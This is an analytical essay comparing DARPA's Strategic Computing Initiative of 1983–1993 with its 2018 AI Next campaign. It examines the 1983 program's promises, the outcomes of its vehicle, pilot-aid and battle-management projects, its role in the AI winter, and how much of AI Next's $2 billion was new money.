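# DARPA's AI Next Campaign (2018) Compared with the Strategic Computing Initiative (1983–1993)

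## What DARPA promised in 1983

Strategic Computing, first called the Strategic Computing Initiative, was a United States military research program that ran from 1983 to 1993. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech, reason and plan. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent about $1 billion on it and did not reach that goal, though parts of the work succeeded. On 7 September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing programs in artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts of government AI spending cite the earlier program as a warning, and the worry is that DARPA has repeated its mistake with AI Next.

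DARPA's 1983 promises are fairly easy to establish because its plan, *Strategic Computing* (28 October 1983), contains dates, vocabulary sizes and processing speeds. Roland and Shiman's history, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002), explains how the agency came to make those promises. DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its money, so the book is not an official account, but it is not fully independent either.

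President Eisenhower created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It funds high-risk research for the armed forces through program managers, who serve for limited terms and have unusual freedom to choose problems and people. In 1981 it had 147 employees and a budget of $576 million. DARPA develops an idea until someone has shown that it works, then tries to pass it to a military service or a company, a step it calls transition.

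DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), had supported AI since the 1960s, at first with little scrutiny. But George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wanted milestones and "mid-term exams" for every project. At the start of the 1970s, about 60 percent of the office's money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied work. According to Roland and Shiman, Heilmeier roughly reversed those proportions. People in the field call a sharp fall in funding and interest after disappointment an AI winter, though Roland and Shiman use the milder term "autumn" for this episode. A hype cycle is the sequence of inflated promises, disappointment and lost support that leads to an AI winter.

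Expert systems revived hopes for AI around 1980. These programs apply if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. A rule for an aircraft might be "if fuel pressure drops while the pump is working, suspect a stuck valve." A rule "fires" when the program examines it and responds to it, and one firing could take tens of thousands of computer instructions. By 1983 such programs could diagnose some diseases and help to maintain locomotives. The Good Science Project's account of Strategic Computing's military applications notes that purists in AI research found expert systems unexciting, but that the systems made money, which little else in AI did.

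### How Kahn and Cooper sold the program

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the protocols of the internet, took over IPTO in 1979. He thought three fields were ready for rapid progress: microelectronics, computers with many processors working in parallel, and AI. He wanted substantial new funding for the university laboratories working on them. Robert Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, became director of DARPA in July 1981 and liked the idea.

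The timing was good. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. The new Reagan administration was expanding the defense budget, and Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, had told him the president meant to double it in five years.

Japan's Fifth Generation project explains why Congress funded Strategic Computing better than it explains why DARPA wanted the program. Kahn's first draft, of September 1982, made competition with Japan its main argument, but the draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and came home convinced that the Japanese were behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks on Capitol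 Hill. It worked there because Congress was already alarmed, in particular by *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to dominate AI. One senior congressional aide told Cooper that $50 million for the first year was too little.

Cooper and Kahn agreed that a program was needed but disagreed about what kind. Kahn believed in technology push. He argued that building general capabilities would lead to valuable applications, though nobody could say in advance which ones or when. He liked to compare this to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers could have described beforehand what they would find. Cooper believed in demand pull, which means choosing an application first and then developing whatever it requires. He also had to get the money, and "technology base" meant little to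 generals and members of Congress, who would want to know what weapon they were buying and when it would arrive.

Cooper's influence on the plan grew with each draft. In the September 1982 draft, Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and expected only one or two military applications to get properly under way in that time. The May 1983 draft had three, but they accounted for just $130.5 million of a $689 million first phase. Kahn went into the hospital for surgery in September 1983, and in his absence Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory" when he returned. He agreed to supply the timetables Cooper wanted on condition that nobody's name appear on the plan. To fill in the timetables, he asked researchers around the country where their fields might stand in five or ten years with enough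 money, and told them to be ambitious but realistic.

### The pyramid and the timeline

DARPA's October 1983 plan uses two diagrams, a pyramid and a timeline. The pyramid's bottom layer is infrastructure, such as networks and research machines. The layers above it are, in order, microelectronics, computer architectures, "intelligent functions" such as vision and speech, and three military applications. The overall goal, a broad base of machine intelligence technology, is at the top. The timeline shows milestones for every layer from 1984 to 1993.

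Kahn read the pyramid from the bottom up, with better chips making better computers possible and better computers making AI possible. The October text works from the top down. The applications set the requirements for the intelligent functions, which set those for the architectures, which in turn set those for the chips. For example, a driverless vehicle has to see, which requires a very fast processor, and making that processor small enough to fit in the vehicle requires new chips.

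Roland and Shiman call the pyramid and the timeline incompatible, both because their arrows point in opposite directions and because they treat deadlines differently. In Kahn's picture, it matters little which application appears at the top or in what year. If one layer is late, whatever rests on it is late too, and researchers meanwhile follow the most promising lead. The timeline sets a specific demonstration for a specific year, so every layer beneath has to deliver a specific component before then. Suppose the vehicle's builders need a vision computer in 1988 and the computer designers are still comparing prototypes. The builders can wait and miss the date, or they can buy an existing machine, in which case the application no longer drives the development of new technology. A July 1983 draft had conceded that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody can schedule.

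DARPA left itself room to change the plan. It described the plan as a dynamic process, warned readers not to treat the charts as a closed schedule, and said an underwater vehicle might replace the one on land. The early budget also looks more like Kahn's program than Cooper's. Over the first three years, DARPA planned to spend $48 million of $295 million, about a sixth, on applications and $159 million on the technology base, although it expected the applications' share to grow quickly in the late 1980s. Still, the chapter on management, which covers review panels, electronic mail and contracts, gives builders no procedure to follow when an application needs a component that research has not yet produced.

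### The targets

DARPA chose one application for each military service. The Army's was the Autonomous Land Vehicle. DARPA described a reconnaissance vehicle that could drive itself up to 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. It would plan a route from a digital map, avoid obstacles the map did not show, work out its position from landmarks, and identify and report targets when it arrived.

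DARPA estimated that navigation alone would require the vehicle to have an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could fire 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had 2,000 rules on average and fired 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle therefore needed about three times as many rules and 70 to 140 times the speed.

Vision was harder, and DARPA estimated that it would require 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional computers of the day managed 30 million to 40 million, so the new machine had to be roughly 250 to 3,300 times faster. It also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 200 to 500 pounds and draw less than a kilowatt.

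These were rough figures. Eleven pages later in the plan, the vehicle's long-range vision task requires a trillion operations a second, ten to a hundred times the earlier estimate. DARPA had scaled up the earlier estimate from laboratory experiments, and it gave no derivation for the later one. Machine vision was then very slow. The plan describes a university robot that could steer itself down a corridor with obstacles in it, but had to stop after every meter to analyze the scene for 15 minutes. DARPA estimated that walking pace would require about a thousand times more computing. At 60 kilometers an hour, a vehicle covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so the same method would have to work outdoors and run 15,000 times faster.

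The Air Force was to get the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems that would act as an extra crew member. It would monitor the aircraft's systems, advise on tactics and learn its pilot's habits. If a wing was damaged in combat, for instance, the Associate might reset the controls to the sensitivity that pilot preferred. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, processed perhaps 100 times faster than 1983 technology allowed. The pilot would talk to the Associate, so it would have to recognize words spoken through a face mask, under several times the force of gravity, in noise of up to 115 decibels.

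Battle Management, a system for the Navy, would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group. It was supposed to guess at the enemy's intentions and rank the guesses, propose courses of action, simulate the outcome of each, explain its reasoning and draft the orders. It would also revise its own rules after each phase of a battle. DARPA estimated that the system would need 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion instructions a second to understand English. It acknowledged that no existing system directly helped a commander to generate or weigh options in this way.

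Underneath the applications, each intelligent function had its own dated objectives:

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Model simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise | Commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Paragraph-length intelligence reports on a single subject |
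| 1989–90 | Recognize landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | 200 words from any speaker in severe noise | A planning assistant that converses with its user |
| 1992–93 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 10,000 words from any speaker, with natural grammar, in moderate noise | A system for several users that understands streams of text and explains its analysis |

The last speech objective alone called for about 20 billion instructions a second.

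Most of the plan's numbers measure quantities of computing, such as instructions or rules per second, which DARPA had good reason to expect parallel machines to increase. But a vehicle with a fast enough computer would still have needed a program that could tell a shadow from a ditch. DARPA conceded in the plan that existing programs recognized objects only in highly specific settings and that somebody would have to find techniques that generalized, yet none of the plan's figures show how far away those techniques were. Similarly, the slowest part of building an expert system was getting knowledge out of the expert and into usable form, and a target of 20,000 rules did not make that any quicker. DARPA itself cautioned that its rule rates were "for comparison purposes only". The speech objectives are better in this respect because they specify what the system must recognize, from whom and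 in how much noise, so an outsider could check whether it did.

DARPA asked for $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and left later budgets to depend on progress. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, which is the total if spending stays at $150 million a year after 1986. DARPA based that annual figure on staffing. It estimated that ten new research communities and another five to ten for applications, each with at least 100 professionals, would cost close to $150 million a year around the program's peak. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

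### Critics and defenders

The most persistent opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion of nuclear war at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. Severo Ornstein, one of its leading voices, had worked with Kahn in the 1960s on the winning proposal to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published an assessment of the plan in *Computers and People* in 1985. According to Roland and Shiman, the group had both moral and technical objections. It argued that the applications would end in weapons that decided for themselves whom to kill. Ornstein also said that AI had been "full of false promises and hype", and he and the AI researcher Terry Winograd thought computers too unreliable to be trusted with nuclear weapons. The complaint about false promises applies to the plan itself,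 but the argument about reliability bears more directly on Reagan's missile defense program, which he had announced in March 1983 and which many people confused with Strategic Computing.

Two members of the Pentagon's advisory panel had similar doubts, though neither was hostile to military computing. Robert Everett had played a key part in building the computerized air defense system of the 1950s, and Frederick Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers. The Defense Science Board's report of December 1984 endorsed DARPA's applications, but both men dissented on AI. Everett thought the services needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed computing power. Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". He feared that it would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not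 ready to be solved, and he recommended powerful microcomputers instead, which the commercial market was already developing.

Roland and Shiman are not much troubled by the exaggeration. They argue that promoters of big science projects always oversell them, and do so more as the price rises; the promoters of nuclear power had once promised electricity too cheap to meter. This is a persuasive account of how Washington works, but it doesn't show that Brooks was wrong about what was ready.

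The program also had serious defenders. *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (Stefik 1985), an assessment in *Communications of the ACM*, found it ambitious, with problems of definition and perhaps too tight a schedule, "but basically sound". Stefik would therefore have seen a missed milestone as a reason to allow more time. Brooks would have argued that if the problems were not ripe, more time and money would only keep good researchers away from work they could have finished.

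## What Strategic Computing delivered by 1993

Of the three military applications that DARPA promised in 1983, only the Navy's came into regular use. DARPA canceled the Army's driverless vehicle in 1988, and the Air Force's Pilot's Associate never entered service. Some of the underlying research went much better, and speech recognition reached the most ambitious target in the plan.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

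In August 1984 DARPA chose Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver, to build the vehicle. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. The vehicle was a fiberglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high, with a video camera on top. Its computers looked for the edges of the road in each picture, calculated where the middle was and steered along it.

Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, wanted a demanding timetable. Roland and Shiman report that he asked vision researchers what they could do and by when, added about 20 percent to their answers, and then settled for a compromise that the researchers still thought was too hard. DARPA also added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned.

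| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about a kilometer of fairly straight paved road | 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), 870 meters of it under visual control |
| November 1985 | Straight road at up to 10 km/h, a sharp curve at 3 km/h, and a turn at a junction | Passed |
| Summer 1987 | Cross open country by a route the vehicle chose from a digital map | Drove around gullies, bushes and rocks, a first for an autonomous vehicle |
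| November 1987 | Follow a road with plastic trash cans in the way | Averaged 14 km/h with a top speed of 20 km/h, and passed the cans at up to 8 km/h |

The 1983 target was 60 kilometers an hour across country. The fastest demonstration reached a third of that speed on a much easier surface. The first demonstration was also easier than it sounds, because the rules let the vehicle drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. The cross-country test came closest to what DARPA had originally described.

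Following a road was far harder than DARPA or Martin had expected. The software behaved differently from month to month as the light changed. In the fall, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the asphalt and disrupted the software. Maryland's first road-following program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. The replacement assumed that the ground was flat. A third program handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

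The demonstrations made matters worse because Kelly invited the press to watch, so any failure would be public, and Martin's engineers concentrated on passing the next test. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company could not try it in a parking lot. DARPA had also wanted university researchers to test their vision work on the vehicle, but Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before its June 1986 demonstration, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. The emphasis on speed also ruled out work that researchers do best slowly, such as finding good ways to divide an image into parts.

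Cooper had expected the applications to draw new technology out of the laboratories, but their deadlines led engineers to buy whatever already worked. Little new technology was available anyway, because DARPA had signed its contracts in the wrong order. MIT did not get its contract for vision algorithms until August 1985, a year after Martin got its contract and three months after the first demonstration.

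On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best performance, DARPA officials and researchers met at the Denver site to review it. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Martin's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, at a cost of $3 million to $4 million a year, but few wanted it. The Army had no requirement for a robotic vehicle either, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency. The first phase had cost more than $13 million.

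Carnegie Mellon continued with its own vehicle. Its researchers had proposed NavLab, a converted Chevrolet van, in 1985 because they could not get enough time on Martin's machine. NavLab's early tests ran at ten centimeters a second, and failures were acceptable. Its successor, NavLab II, was a military truck that reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. It used neural networks (programs that learn from examples), which Strategic Computing had discounted.

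The demonstrations wasted effort, but even without them DARPA probably would not have got its reconnaissance vehicle within the ten-year program, because the problem was too hard. In 1991 the Carnegie Mellon group was still reporting that no single perception system could cope with every kind of road, let alone open country.

### The Pilot's Associate and Battle Management

In February 1986 DARPA gave contracts for the Pilot's Associate to two teams, led by Lockheed ($13.2 million) and McDonnell Aircraft ($8.8 million). Both companies also invested their own money, hoping for an advantage when the Air Force ordered its next fighter. The design combined five expert systems, one each for mission planning, aircraft systems, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot.

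Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. According to the Good Science Project, this was not behind schedule, because the planners expected to move the software to parallel computers around 1990. McDonnell's team did poorly, and its contract ended in 1990.

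Accounts differ on why nothing came of Lockheed's success. Roland and Shiman rely on Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, who blamed a change of orders soon after the demonstration. DARPA, under political pressure to show products, told the Air Force to stop experimenting and build something ready for an existing aircraft, so the engineers chose safer technology. Officials called the final version, shown in June 1992, an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought its displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

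The Good Science Project puts more weight on missing technology. The software could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where the aircraft involved would end up. The expert systems also gave the pilot conflicting advice, because each had its own objective. Lockheed's engineers reduced that problem with a "plan and goal graph", which inferred what the pilot was trying to do and fitted the advice to it. In a 1991 paper, Lizza and Sheila Banks wrote that the design had often needed technology that did not exist. This suggests that the change of orders mattered less than Lizza's later complaints imply.

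The Navy got better value from Strategic Computing. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, DARPA set up a test room that received the same data as the real command center. Officers tried each version of the software there and told the developers what was wrong with it. The first expert system, which arrived in June 1986, tracked the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped assign them to missions. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours. Officers could question it in ordinary naval English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. The fleet also received a later system for comparing campaign strategies.

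Carnegie Mellon built another shipboard system, which the Navy tested on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* from early 1986. It was meant to identify threats to the carrier group and recommend responses. The Navy found it useful enough to take on a six-month tour, though it could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers had no security clearances, so they worked with invented data and delivered updates twice a year without seeing the information the system would process.

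Roland and Shiman conclude that a military service has to want an application and help pay for it. The Army's indifference to its vehicle supports this, but the Air Force strongly backed the Pilot's Associate and still did not get a usable system. The Navy's first task was also easier. Headquarters already had data on the readiness of its own ships, and a delay of 90 minutes did no harm. Guessing an enemy's intentions, which the 1983 plan had also called for, would have been much harder.

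### Which components worked

Speech recognition succeeded largely because of statistics. Researchers reduced spoken English to 48 basic sounds plus silence. Their programs used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely a stretch of signal is to represent a particular sound. These models cannot distinguish "right" from "write", so the researchers added counts of which words tend to occur together, which make "right" much more likely after "turn".

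By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy. By the end of the program, systems could recognize 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker in moderate noise, as the plan had required. Roland and Shiman say that work on natural language also beat its targets for vocabulary and error rates. But the subject matter could be very narrow. One system for understanding text began with Navy reports on broken air compressors.

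Expert systems were the bigger disappointment, because all three applications depended on them. DARPA wanted a generic "shell", a reasoning program into which users could load rules on any subject. It hoped the shell would handle 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second. In 1984 it hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young companies that Edward Feigenbaum had helped to start. Their shells had to plan, handle uncertain information, compare hypothetical situations and explain their conclusions. Researchers had programmed each of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them all in one program.

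Neither IntelliCorp nor Teknowledge succeeded. IntelliCorp's researchers each solved their own part of the problem, but nobody made the parts work together. Teknowledge's shell was late, and the company could not sell it. The shell was written in LISP, which AI researchers favored, but General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, wanted the more widely used C. Both companies went back to consulting and building systems for individual customers.

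Jack Schwartz, a New York University computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought this outcome was predictable. He had argued that expert systems relied on clever specialized programming and had no general principles behind them, which would leave nothing general to put in a shell. The Navy's systems are consistent with his view, since their builders wrote them for one headquarters and one kind of ship. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's project, came to a similar conclusion in 1993, writing that the technology of the time "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

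Vision fell furthest short of its goals. DARPA's 1987 plan no longer included the goal, set for 1993, of reconnaissance in changing surroundings. Computers had become fast enough to process the images, but nobody had found a general method for interpreting them.

Strategic Computing succeeded in producing faster computers. DARPA funded several parallel designs, and the best known was the Connection Machine, built by the company Thinking Machines. The second model had about 65,000 small processors, and by 1988 it could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. That is roughly the bottom of the range DARPA had estimated for the vehicle's vision, although the estimate was in instructions, which are not quite the same measure as arithmetic operations. DARPA had correctly predicted how fast computers would improve, but vision did not improve with them as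 DARPA had expected.

These machines were hard to program. A parallel computer is fast only if the programmer can split a task into pieces that run at the same time, and in much of AI each step depends on the one before. DARPA made the problem worse when money ran short in 1986 and Stephen Squires, who managed the computer projects, protected the hardware. Between January and July, that year's budget for prototypes fell from $19.5 million to $18.7 million, while software tools fell from $10.1 million to $4.5 million, and performance modeling and algorithms from $10.7 million to $1.7 million. In May 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the software was still too primitive to make such machines useful. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

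Roland and Shiman also count the program's infrastructure as a success. It included MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips designed by university researchers. By DARPA's estimate, the program had helped about 220 students earn master's degrees or doctorates in computer science by the fall of 1988.

### Did DART repay the money?

Defenders of the program often point to DART, which helped plan the movement of military cargo. Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to" have contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing. They do not say who made the claim or give a figure for the savings.

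The claim is also limited to AI. AI research within the program cost about $20 million a year in 1986 and 1987. At that rate, it would have cost roughly $200 million over ten years, a fifth of the whole program's cost, though the applications would add to that. DART may well have saved a great deal, since even small improvements are worth a lot when moving an army overseas. But an estimate of the savings would have to compare the actual deployment with what planners would have done without the software, and Roland and Shiman offer no such comparison.

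### How the program ended

Strategic Computing never received its planned budget. It spent $68 million in fiscal year 1985 instead of $95 million, partly because one line of chip research moved to Reagan's missile defense program. In December 1985 the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act imposed automatic cuts across the government. Reagan exempted missile defense and military personnel, so other defense programs lost more. Strategic Computing had $104 million in 1986 and about the same in 1987, and peaked at $132 million in 1988. Over those four years it received about three-quarters of what DARPA had planned.

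These cuts explain why Carnegie Mellon got one NavLab van when it had hoped for as many as five, and why some applications never received the parallel computers planned for them. Some insiders blame the cuts for the program's failures, but the cuts don't explain the failures in vision and expert systems. The budget for AI research dropped only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987. Vision research needed a method for interpreting images that nobody had thought of, and more money would not have supplied it.

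Staff turnover did more damage to the plan as a whole. Cooper, Kahn and Conway all left in 1985, and by the end of that year only four of the program's planners were still at DARPA. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted. Saul Amarel, who succeeded Kahn, doubted that generic AI systems were feasible and wanted software for specific tasks. Schwartz, who followed Amarel, objected to planning toward machine intelligence at all. He compared it to rowing to the moon, where extra rowers don't help. He thought DARPA should wait for promising opportunities, as a surfer waits for a wave.

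In the late 1980s parallel computing was gaining momentum, and Schwartz moved money toward Squires's machines. Squires aimed for a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. In 1983 DARPA had wanted fast computers to run intelligent programs, but now it looked for problems that suited fast computers and found them in large scientific calculations. In December 1991 Congress put into law a government-wide program for high-performance computing, which gave this work a new name and more money.

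DARPA let the name Strategic Computing fall out of use. It published its last annual report on the program in 1988. A plan for a second phase, which DARPA never released, listed machine intelligence under software instead of giving it its own layer of the pyramid. In March 1990 the agency's director, Craig Fields, testified on the budget without mentioning the program. The program ended on 30 June 1993, and Congress did not ask what had become of machine intelligence.

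### The cost and the verdicts

The program cost $1,000,417,775.68 according to DARPA's accounts, which Roland obtained through a freedom of information request in 1998. This figure is inexact because the documents do not show whether the sums were spent or only committed, and because secret money also passed through the budget. A former DARPA official estimated that about as much secret money came in as went out.

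Roland and Shiman conclude that the program "failed for want of connection". Parts of it succeeded, but DARPA never joined them into a system. This explanation fits the shells and the vehicle's early years well. It fits vision less well because the component itself was missing, and Roland and Shiman acknowledge that no plan can connect components nobody has invented yet. They still think DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research program, and more effectively than most. They don't compare it with other programs in any detail, so this judgment is mostly an informed impression.

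Salisbury, a researcher on defense technology, judges the program more harshly than Roland and Shiman do in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020). Salisbury agrees that speech and language did well and that ambitious projects can produce useful results even when they fail, but argues that the program "over-promised and under-delivered" and that a few good results look small beside the $1 billion cost and the original goals. The two verdicts rest on much the same facts, but Salisbury measures the program against what DARPA promised, while Roland and Shiman expect less of research and assume that its promoters exaggerate. Salisbury's standard is fairer for judging DARPA's dealings with Congress, which approved the money based on those promises.

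Roland and Shiman criticize the silence at the end of the program. They argue that agencies promise whatever they must to get money and obscure the results when they fail, so Congress should require a review after any project on this scale. But by some estimates 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail, and a review that treated every failure as waste would push managers toward safe work, much as the demonstrations did at Martin Marietta. Still, without a review, nobody at DARPA had to explain in public why the speech work had met its targets and the vision work had not, which the planners of a later AI program would have needed to know.

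### Did it cause the AI winter?

In *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2021) write that Strategic Computing failed badly in the Pentagon's view and led to a long AI winter.

The dates don't fit, because Roland and Shiman describe the AI winter as already under way when Schwartz arrived in September 1987. Strategic Computing was then four years old, the land vehicle was about to give its best demonstration, and the program's largest annual budget was still to come. The trouble began in the commercial market, where sales of specialized LISP computers collapsed as ordinary workstations became more powerful. Start-ups were also failing to produce software as quickly as their investors expected. The limits of expert systems lay behind both problems, and even Feigenbaum eventually conceded that the first generation had been narrow and brittle.

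General budget cuts are a weaker explanation, since they barely affected DARPA's AI research in 1986 and 1987. The large reductions came later. Between 1987 and 1989, Schwartz's office cut its spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million because he thought the ideas were not ready.

Strategic Computing still bears some responsibility for the AI winter. DARPA had encouraged the high expectations of the early 1980s, and two of the start-ups that disappointed their investors were its contractors for generic expert systems. Ciocca and colleagues are right that overpromising did harm, but the program's failure did not start the winter, because companies and investors were already disappointed with the expert systems they had paid for. DARPA then made the winter worse by withdrawing its funding.

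## What DARPA announced and funded in 2018

Steven Walker, DARPA's director, announced AI Next on 7 September 2018, at the end of the agency's sixtieth-anniversary conference near Washington. The campaign's aim, according to DARPA (2018), was to transform computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". Unlike the 1983 plan, the announcement did not include a timeline, processing-speed requirements or a specific machine to build.

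The idea of a computer as a partner was almost as old as the agency. Peter Highnam, Walker's deputy, who led the campaign, traced it to J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people thinking with a computer as they would with a colleague. To show what a partner would need, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Highnam, 2019) described people in a war zone who make a snap judgment about the cause of a problem and then ignore evidence against it. They would switch off a machine that kept interrupting to state the obvious, so a useful one would have to know when to speak and what to say, and for that it would need a good idea of what each person already knew.

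### The three waves of AI

DARPA justified AI Next with a history of AI in three waves. In the first, from the 1960s to the 1980s, researchers wrote rules by hand, as in the expert systems of Strategic Computing. Tax software still works this way. In the second, from the 1990s, machine learning programs learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data. DARPA wanted AI Next to start a third wave, of systems that adapt to their context and explain themselves. Prabhakar, an earlier DARPA director, had used the same scheme before the campaign in the talk *Powerful But Limited*.

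The dates in DARPA's three-wave scheme are too neat. Strategic Computing's best result, in speech recognition, came from statistical learning in the 1980s, when, under the scheme, researchers were still writing rules. The scheme is a reasonable summary of what most researchers were doing at a given time, but the first two waves did not show that a third was coming, or that it would need methods very different from machine learning.

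DARPA found that machine learning needed a lot of good training data, adapted badly when conditions changed, came with few performance guarantees and could not explain its results. Highnam illustrated the problem with guarantees at a March 2019 Senate hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). He showed the senators a photograph of a panda to which researchers had added faint noise. People still saw a panda, but a well-trained program was highly confident that it was a gibbon. In another example, a small sticker made a program mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

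Walker told reporters that a soldier who asked a target-recognition system to justify its choice could get only a confidence percentage. DARPA thought commanders would not trust such systems until the systems could explain their choices. Andres Vila, an engineer whose team had just won an Army contest for classifying radio signals, disagreed, predicting in Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army & Team Platypus* (2018) that trust would come from seeing AI work consistently in real situations. That may be right for radio signals, where an operator can check many answers against known transmitters, but it is less convincing for rare combat decisions, where there is no long record to judge by.

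### Competition with China

Reporters treated China as a main reason for the spending, although DARPA's press release did not mention it. In 2017 the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Defense Department pledges billions toward artificial intelligence research* (Harwell, 2018) quotes an interview with Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who called AI Next "a massive deal." He thought it was the first sign that the United States would match China's seriousness about AI. China's plan had much the same effect in Washington as Japan's Fifth Generation project had in 1983, although Japan had been a commercial rival and China was also a military one.

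The Pentagon had also fallen out with Silicon Valley. In June 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Some researchers told Harwell that DARPA seemed to be using its funding to signal that others would help the military if Google would not.

Others doubted that the research could achieve its goals. Ron Brachman, who had managed DARPA's AI programs until 2005, told the same anniversary conference that it would probably take "some gigantic Manhattan Project" to give a machine the competence of a three-year-old. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) reported the remark and added that DARPA officials had been opaque about how their research would produce explanations a soldier could use in battle.

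### How much of the $2 billion was new

Walker called AI Next a five-year plan that would cover all of DARPA's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. The $2 billion, about $400 million a year, therefore included programs already running, such as Explainable AI, which had $17.4 million in fiscal year 2018.

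Most of the $2 billion was probably money that DARPA would have spent on AI anyway. Breaking Defense reported that AI spending would rise by 25 percent in 2019, to $400 million, and that $100 million of this was additional. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a 25 percent rise implies previous spending of $320 million a year and a $100 million rise implies $300 million. At those rates, DARPA would have spent $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion over five years without the campaign, which leaves $400 million to $500 million of new money.

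Cornillie, in *Can Pentagon Bridge Artificial Intelligence's 'Valley of Death'?*, calculated that DARPA had already planned to spend $448 million on AI in 2019, up from $307 million in 2017. At that rate it would spend $2.24 billion over five years, so it could have kept its promise without any further increase. DARPA later asked for $409 million for 2020, according to Inside Defense, and $459 million for 2021, according to Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*.

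DARPA's budget papers allow a closer check on part of the total. In early 2018, before the announcement, DARPA expected to spend $376.9 million on information and communications technology in fiscal year 2020. In March 2019 it asked for $442.6 million. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) attributes the extra $65.6 million to new AI programs. That is about a sixth of the $409 million request, close to the share that Walker's figures imply. The main AI project within this budget grew from $96.9 million to $161.2 million between 2019 and 2020:

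| Reason for the change | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Three programs starting in 2020 | +63.7 |
| Four continuing programs that grew | +30.7 |
| A translation program nearing its end | −5.1 |
| A one-year addition by Congress in 2019 | −25.0 |
| Net change | +64.3 |

So the campaign did pay for new research. But some AI money was in other budgets, where the increase is harder to interpret. DARPA's request for basic research in mathematics and computer science rose by $32 million in 2020, while its request for basic research as a whole rose by less than $10 million. Most of the $32 million must therefore have come from other basic research.

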